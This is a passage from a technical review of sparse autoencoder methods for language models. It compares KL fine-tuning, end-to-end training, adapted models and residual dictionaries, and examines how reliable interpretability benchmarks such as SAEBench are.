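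The language model may be much more sensitive to errors in a few directions than in the rest. Suppose the Fisher matrix F has two eigenvalues of 10 and a hundred of 0.1, and the SAE makes errors of the same size along all 102 directions. The two most sensitive directions contain 2% of the squared error but cause 67% of the damage (20 ÷ (20 + 10)). A rank-2 update that fixed the errors in those two directions would close most of the gap. It would work because the model is sensitive there, whatever caused the errors.

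The gains from fixing two separate errors can also overlap, because for small errors the damage grows with the square of the error. If two unrelated errors push the activation equally far in the same sensitive direction, fixing either one halves the total push and so cuts the damage by 75%. Fixing the other then removes only the remaining 25%. This overlap alone wouldn't produce the near-zero gain that Karvonen found, because the second fix would keep a third of the benefit it has on its own, but it could account for part of the shortfall.

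Every method is limited by what a fixed number of active latents can represent, which would have a similar effect. If fine-tuning the SAE has already brought the loss close to the lowest that 80 active latents allow, any later method can reduce it only slightly, even if it fixes a different error.

Some results count against a single shared error. End-to-end training on Llama ended with a loss 0.03 nats lower than adaptation, so it removed some error that adaptation on 100 million tokens had not. In Karvonen's runs with 20 active latents, the short KL stage did worse than training on both terms throughout, so some of the correctable error wasn't easy to correct at that sparsity. The small maps recover only about 60% of the fine-tuning gain. The rest seems to need changes to individual latents or to the encoder, unless the maps were too small.

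Chen and colleagues found that most of the improvement from adaptation came from loss reductions of between 0.01 and 1 nat on many tokens, with no separate group of tokens that improved dramatically. This pattern fits a widespread, regular error better than a few serious failures. But the breakdown covers only one method, so it can't show whether other methods remove the same error.

A direct way to test whether both methods remove the same error would be to fine-tune an SAE, adapt a model around an unchanged copy of that SAE, and compare how much each method lowers KL divergence on each token. If the error is shared, both methods should help the same tokens by similar amounts. One could also compare how each method changes the activations just after the adapted layer. The evidence so far supports the claim that much of the removable error is easy to remove, but it doesn't establish that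 there is only one such error.

### How far better local training goes

Some of the gap that KL fine-tuning closes may come from imperfect MSE training, which could be fixed without an output objective. More data and a wider dictionary hardly helped the local SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained, but a better training method might.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes a method that keeps the usual reconstruction objective and constrains the encoder. Each latent has an encoder row w, which detects it, and a dictionary direction d, which it adds to the reconstruction. The latent's alignment score is the dot product w · d. In public SAEs for several models, the scores fell into two groups, with many near 1 and a substantial number near 0. A latent with a score near 0 barely responds when the activation moves along d.

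The reason to want a score of 1 is clearest with a single latent and no biases. Perfect reconstruction means x = (w · x)d. Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives w · x = (w · x)(w · d), so w · d must be 1. Brzozowski and Chung enforce this for every latent by training a free vector a and computing the encoder row from it:

w = a + ((1 − a · d) ÷ ‖d‖²) d

If d = (1, 0) and a = (0.2, 0.7), then w = (1, 0.7). The constraint fixes the part of the encoder row along d and lets the rest learn. When the activation moves by t along d, an active latent's value rises by t, so its contribution to the reconstruction also moves by t along d. This argument holds exactly only for a single latent. In a full dictionary, overlapping latents respond to each other's directions, so the case for the constraint rests on experiments.

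At matched L0, the constraint improved both explained variance and loss recovered in ReLU SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The improvement held at all three widths, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The constraint also helped TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma, mainly when they had many active latents. About 20% of the latents in the narrowest ReLU SAEs trained without the constraint never fired, and the constraint reduced this to nearly zero. Since L0 was the same, the gain didn't come from using more latents per token, though having more usable latents to choose from may have contributed.

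In a larger run with 500 million tokens, the aligned SAEs with a width of 65,000 on Gemma reconstructed better than the public SAEs that accompany SAEBench, a set of interpretability tests. Karvonen used SAEs from the same collection for his fine-tuning experiments, so better local training can improve on the kind of SAE whose loss gap the short KL stage reduced.

How much of the gap this closes is unknown, because Brzozowski and Chung plot loss recovered relative to zero-ablation and give no losses in nats. In Neuronpedia's figures for an SAE on the same layer of Gemma, one percentage point of loss recovered equals about 0.095 nats, most of that SAE's 0.11-nat gap. The conversion is rough because the two sources use different text and SAEs, but a barely visible difference in the plot could be a large share of the gap.

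Better reconstruction doesn't always lower the model's loss. Brzozowski and Chung combined their constraint with p-annealing, which gradually changes the sparsity penalty from the L1 norm towards a count of active latents. The combination explained more variance than p-annealing alone at most sparsity levels, but at the highest sparsity, p-annealing alone recovered slightly more of the model's loss.

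The next step is to give an aligned SAE the same 25-million-token KL stage. If that stage closed only 10% of the remaining gap, for example, much of the 20–50% that Karvonen measured would have been due to the SAEs' local training. If it still closed 40%, the MSE target would be the more likely cause. Because the KL stage also lowers the learning rate, the experiment would need a control trained with MSE on the same tokens and learning-rate schedule.

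## What each method costs in interpretability

A smaller loss gap helps little if people can no longer understand the latents. Some SAEs trained end to end had latents at least as easy to describe as those of local SAEs, but others did worse on tests of concept matching and targeted intervention. SAEs with a short KL stage had mixed scores, and adapted models did slightly better on some tests. Many of these differences are smaller than the noise in the tests. There is little evidence about residual dictionaries.

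### Four senses of "interpretable"

An SAE latent that fires on mentions of male professors is interpretable in the sense that it is easy to describe. But it matches the concept "professor" poorly because it ignores women. Switching it off to remove information about gender would also remove information about profession. And if a researcher had fine-tuned the model around the SAE, an explanation that used this latent might not apply to the original model.

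An SAE can do well or badly in four separate respects: whether people can describe its latents, whether the latents match known concepts, whether they allow targeted interventions, and whether an explanation built from them applies to the original model. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) provides standard tests for the first three. Its only test for the fourth is loss recovered, which compares predictions but doesn't measure how the model arrives at them.

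### How the tests work

Automated interpretability measures whether latents can be described. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of the latent. It then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

Sparse probing and absorption measure how well latents match known concepts. For sparse probing, researchers take a concept such as French text and find the k latents whose average values differ most between passages with and without it. The score is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on those latents alone. When k = 1, a high score means a single latent tracks the concept.

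Absorption can occur when one concept implies another. The word "snake" always starts with S, so an SAE can use one fewer active latent by having its "snake" latent also represent the first letter. The latent for words starting with S then fires on most such words but misses a few for no obvious reason. To detect this, researchers train a classifier to recognise first letters from the model's activations. The absorption score (lower is better) counts the cases where the classifier succeeds, the SAE's main latents for that letter fail, and another latent makes up for them.

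The remaining three tests involve interventions. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The classifier is supposed to detect profession but also learns to use gender. Researchers set the n latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

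Suppose a biased classifier is right 65% of the time, removing the gender latents raises this to 77%, and an unbiased classifier is right 95% of the time. The score is then (0.77 − 0.65) ÷ (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.40.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. Researchers remove the n latents most relevant to one class and compare how much accuracy that class's classifier loses with how much the others lose. If removing the "nurse" latents lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 35 points and the others' by an average of 2, that class contributes 0.33 to the score.

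RAVEL measures whether an intervention can change one fact about something without changing related facts. Researchers copy selected latents from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris" and let the model continue the text. The continuation should place Paris in Japan but keep French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

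Of these tests, only RAVEL runs the language model's later layers. The others depend only on the SAE and the activations it receives.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the main tests five times on the same public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. Any variation in the scores was therefore noise. If the standard deviation across runs is s, two SAEs with one run each must differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. (The multiplier is 2.78, from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, times √2, because both scores are noisy.)

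By this standard, a difference of 0.004 is enough on RAVEL, and 0.016 is enough on automated interpretability. On TPP with 50 latents removed, the difference must be 0.083, which is nearly as large as the SAE's average score of 0.094.

SCR and TPP also have a problem that more runs wouldn't fix. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin also tested SAEs on synthetic activations whose true features were known, and with many latents removed, SCR gave lower scores to the SAEs that had recovered those features better. He recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

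Small changes to an SAE, such as KL fine-tuning, are especially hard to assess. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each with three seeds, and only seven of 34 scores could be used to tell the variants apart with confidence. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. The others were RAVEL and two versions of a newer sparse probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five.

Even a repeatable score could be a poor measure of an SAE's usefulness. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs and found that those with better reconstruction at a given sparsity didn't reliably do better on other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn dictionaries nested inside one another, did slightly worse on reconstruction but much better on tests of separating concepts. On several tasks, methods that don't use SAEs did better than every SAE tested.

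In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs trained on vision models, using pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. They matched latents to human-annotated attributes, then checked whether the right latents responded to the change. Only their two scores, for the match and for the response, reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less well to the changes. Doing better on one measure of interpretability therefore doesn't guarantee doing better on another, though these results may not carry over to language models.

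### Dictionaries trained on the output

Braun and colleagues compared automated interpretability scores for local SAEs and end-to-end SAEs with the downstream term. They scored about 200 randomly chosen latents from each. A positive difference in the table means the end-to-end latents scored higher.

| Layer | Similar in | L0: local, end-to-end | Difference in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
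| 2 | L0 | 18.4, 17.9 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| 6 | L0 | 42.8, 36.8 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 |
| 10 | L0 | 74.9, 70.2 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| 2 | Loss gap | 73.5, 36.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| 6 | Loss gap | 69.4, 36.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 10 | Loss gap | 162.7, 70.2 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

At similar L0, interpretability scores did not differ detectably, although the intervals are wide enough to allow a drop of up to 0.07. At a similar loss gap, the end-to-end latents scored higher in layers 2 and 6.

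The higher scores probably come from sparsity rather than better directions. At layer 6, the same end-to-end SAE scored about the same as the local SAE with 42.8 active latents and 0.10 higher than the one with 69.4, so most of the difference is between the two local SAEs. End-to-end training still produces the advantage in practice, because it lets researchers use a sparser code without increasing the loss gap. But sparsity isn't the whole explanation, since the end-to-end SAE at layer 10 used less than half as many latents and scored hardly any higher.

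The test was also fairly lenient. One model wrote a description from the five passages that activated a latent most, and another used it to predict the latent's values on 20 more passages that activated it strongly. An overly broad description would score only slightly lower because the test, unlike the version in SAEBench, didn't include passages where the latent should be off.

Karvonen got a less favourable result with SAEs trained on KL divergence and MSE throughout. Their loss was about the same as that of SAEs given KL training only at the end, but their scores on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR were notably worse, though he shows these only in plots. Given Chanin's results, the lower TPP and SCR scores are weak evidence, but the lower RAVEL score deserves more weight because it barely varies between runs. Chanin didn't audit absorption.

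Karvonen suspects that unshuffled text is the cause. But the SAE trained only on MSE in this comparison received the same text in the same order, so the explanation works only if KL training is more sensitive to unshuffled text. When he tried KL fine-tuning with 32 passages per batch instead of two, which should make each batch more varied, the scores hardly changed. This makes the explanation less likely, at least for fine-tuning.

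The findings of Braun and colleagues and of Karvonen can both be true, partly because they concern different senses of interpretability. Braun and colleagues measured whether latents can be described. Karvonen names four scores that were lower, and none of them measures this. A latent can be interpretable in one sense but not another. For example, the "Paris" latent in the invented model is easy to describe because it fires whenever the text asks for the capital of France. But it merges the country with the request, so nobody could use it to replace France with Japan while leaving the request for a capital in place.

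The objectives also differed. Karvonen penalised errors at the SAE's own layer, while the SAEs that Braun and colleagues scored were trained with a penalty on errors at later layers. They didn't score the plain end-to-end SAEs, whose directions changed with the random seed, so their result isn't evidence that matching the output alone leaves interpretability intact. The missing experiment is to run the SAEBench tests on all three of their SAE types.

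### KL fine-tuning and old labels

A short KL fine-tuning stage had almost opposite effects on ReLU and TopK SAEs. When Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs from the SAEBench collection on 15 million tokens, the ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but did worse on SCR and TPP. The changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. These SAEs tended to improve on SCR and TPP and to do worse on RAVEL and on unlearning, which tests whether suppressing latents removes the model's knowledge of a subject.

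Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because they reconstruct activations less accurately and suffer from shrinkage. This could explain the gains but not the drops in SCR and TPP. In the SAEs he trained from scratch, the KL stage also modestly lowered SCR and TPP, so the direction of the effect on these tests isn't settled. The RAVEL results are probably the most informative, and they suggest that a KL stage helps ReLU SAEs and slightly harms TopK ones.

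Fine-tuning an SAE may also make existing labels for its latents inaccurate. Karvonen found that, by cosine similarity, the KL stage changed the decoder more than the encoder in most of the SAEs measured. Since the encoder determines which text activates a latent, labels based on examples of text should remain more reliable than claims about a latent's effect on the model. The narrower ReLU SAE, whose encoder changed more, may be an exception.

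A latent can fire on different text after fine-tuning even if its new encoder row has a high cosine similarity with the old one. Suppose an activation has a component of 5 along a latent's encoder row and a component of 10 along a perpendicular direction. If fine-tuning rotates the row towards that direction until its cosine similarity with the old row is 0.98, the latent's value becomes 0.98 × 5 + 0.20 × 10, or about 6.9. If the row rotates equally far the other way, the value is about 2.9, and a TopK SAE may leave the latent out. Karvonen's plots cover only the middle half of the latents, so they don't show how far the most changed quarter moved.

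Running the old and new SAEs on the same text would be a more direct check. Researchers could then keep the labels of latents that still fire in the same places and relabel the rest. Fine-tuning only the decoder, as in *ScopeSAE*, avoids most of this work.

### Adapted models

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* reports SAEBench scores for one TopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, before and after Chen and colleagues adapted the model to it. The table shows some of these scores next to the smallest reliable differences from Chanin's main results, where available.

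| Test | Original model | Adapted model | Difference | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.253 | 0.260 | +0.007 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 100 removed | 0.400 | 0.526 | +0.126 | – |
| SCR, 500 removed | 0.325 | 0.342 | +0.017 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 removed | 0.128 | 0.184 | +0.056 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 removed | 0.372 | 0.412 | +0.040 | 0.039 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.732 | 0.760 | +0.028 | 0.035 |
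| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.832 | 0.830 | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 | +0.005 | – |

Chen and colleagues describe the improvements in SCR, TPP and sparse probing as meaningful. Of the seven scores with a threshold, only TPP with 500 latents removed shows a difference above its threshold, by 0.001, and that is one of the settings in which scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. The thresholds are approximate because they come from a different SAE on the same layer. If Chen and colleagues used the same seed for both models, some of the noise would cancel and smaller differences could be real.

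The average SCR score rose from 0.289 to 0.314 across seven settings, but nearly three quarters of the rise comes from the setting with 100 latents removed. In the other six, the average gain was 0.008. TPP rose more consistently, in all seven settings, but these share the same data and classifiers, so the seven gains aren't independent evidence. On this evidence, adaptation doesn't noticeably harm the latents and may help slightly.

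Any such help must come from adapters placed before the SAE, because none of the tests in the table runs the later layers. Chen and colleagues put adapters on all layers for this experiment, and the earlier ones change the activations that the SAE receives. If the latents match concepts better, it's because the adapted model represents those concepts differently from the original. The adapters would then improve interpretability in the second and third senses but reduce it in the fourth.

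Chen and colleagues also tested steering, which means changing an activation along a latent's direction in order to change the model's behaviour. They replaced each activation x with

x + α(x · v)v

where v is the latent's direction and α sets the strength. Since v has length one, this multiplies the activation's component along v by 1 + α and leaves everything else alone. They picked four latents and used another language model to write short texts on each latent's topic. Good steering should make these texts more likely without doing the same for unrelated texts, such as recipes and legal writing.

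The table shows how much this effect changed when the adapted model was steered instead of the original. Log-likelihoods are rescaled so that the values before steering run from 0 to 100, and the margins are 90% intervals.

| Latent | Texts on the topic | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.86 ± 0.82 | −0.84 ± 0.43 |
| San Francisco | 0.97 ± 0.76 | 0.06 ± 0.20 |
| Donald Trump | 2.50 ± 0.56 | 0.20 ± 0.40 |
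| Covid-19 | 0.44 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.06 |

For all four latents, steering raised the likelihood of texts on the topic more in the adapted model, with no clear increase for unrelated texts. The gains are small, and a 95% interval for the machine learning result would include zero. Chen and colleagues also chose the steering strength α separately for each model, so part of the difference could come from a luckier choice for the adapted model. Four hand-picked latents are too few to represent a dictionary of more than 18,000.

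Unlike most of the SAEBench tests, steering depends on the later layers, so it could detect a benefit from adapters after the SAE. But a stronger response in the adapted model doesn't show that the original model uses the Donald Trump direction in the same way.

### A second dictionary to label

Residual dictionaries leave the language model and the old latents unchanged, so the main concern is how interpretable the new latents are. Koriagin and colleagues used two automated tests to score all 1,024 latents in their chemistry dictionary and a random 1,024 from the original SAE. In detection, the kind of test SAEBench uses, a language model predicts which passages activate a latent. In fuzzing, the model judges whether the words highlighted in a passage are the ones that activate the latent.

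| Latents | Mean detection score | Mean fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Residual dictionary | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference of 0.08 in detection scores. The standard deviations were about 0.16, but with so many latents, the uncertainty in the difference is less than 0.01. The choice of text is a bigger problem. Koriagin and colleagues scored the new latents on chemistry text and the old ones on general web pages, so the comparison mixes the quality of the latents with the difficulty of the text. Chemistry's precise vocabulary may make any latent that responds to it easier to describe. Scoring the old latents on chemistry text as well would help separate the two effects.

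A high score would also not cover everything a residual latent does. Suppose the first SAE has a latent for numbers that contributes too much when the text contains a chemical formula. The second dictionary could learn a latent that fires on formulas and subtracts the excess. The label "chemical formulas" would accurately describe the text that activates this latent, but a researcher who examined it alone would miss that it corrects another latent. Nobody has measured how many residual latents work this way.

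Such corrections may be more common in dictionaries trained on the SAE's errors. That would fit Engels and colleagues' finding that latents for nonlinear error scored about five points lower than those for linear error.

Each domain's residual dictionary adds 1,024 latents to label and about five more active latents per token to examine. On UN debates, the first five or so extra latents per token raised explained variance by 0.081, or about 0.016 each. Raising the dictionary's k from 5 to 10 added only 0.007, and raising it from 20 to 50 added 0.010, or about 0.0003 per additional active latent. A small k is therefore a reasonable choice, since a large one makes every explanation longer for little gain.

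Koriagin and colleagues didn't test whether the new latents match labelled concepts or allow targeted interventions. Their examples, such as a latent for oxygen in chemical contexts, suggest that at least some of these latents would do well on sparse probing in chemistry.

### Are faithful features less tidy?

Karvonen suggests, but doesn't test, that end-to-end SAEs could score lower even if they are faithful to the model, because the model's features may be more entangled than the concepts in these tests.

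The defence is plausible for tests that compare latents with human categories. People chose the professions, languages and first letters, and a model need not compute with them. If a model treats male professors as a single category when predicting the next word, a latent for male professors is the correct description, but the SAE would still score lower on SCR and TPP for having it.

It works less well for RAVEL, because that test runs the original model's later layers. If changing the latents of an SAE trained on MSE can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city, the later layers must be able to respond to country and language separately. An end-to-end SAE that can't separate them has missed a distinction that the model can make. The intervention could still succeed by a route the model doesn't normally use, if it creates activations that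 the model never produces by itself. Researchers would have to check this for the particular intervention, but it isn't a reason to disregard the score in general.

Low interpretability scores alone don't show that end-to-end SAEs are more faithful to the original model. If low scores counted as a sign of faithfulness, no result could count against end-to-end training. Supporting the claim requires evidence that these latents describe the original model better in some way that training didn't directly optimise. Stability across random seeds would be one such sign, but the plain end-to-end SAEs lacked it.

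Circuits would provide a stronger test. Researchers could use each dictionary to predict the effect of removing particular latents' contributions from the original model's activations, then remove them and compare the result with the prediction. The test should include kinds of sentences that are rare in ordinary text, because a low average KL divergence guarantees little about them. If end-to-end latents gave more accurate predictions from smaller circuits, their low scores on human concepts would matter much less. Karvonen expects his KL stage to help circuit analysis by shrinking the error terms, but he ran no circuit-level tests. Chen and colleagues also leave open whether adaptation leads to more faithful circuits.

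Another option is to use a model whose features are known in advance. The synthetic activations that Chanin used have 16,384 known features, but no later layers compute anything from them, so an end-to-end SAE has no output to match. A researcher could add an output that depends on, for example, 200 of the features, some of them only in combination. If end-to-end SAEs recovered those features and combinations more accurately than local SAEs did, but scored lower on tests of the individual features, that would be direct evidence that a faithful dictionary can score low on such tests. If they instead learned other directions that gave the same output, the low scores would reflect a real loss of interpretability.
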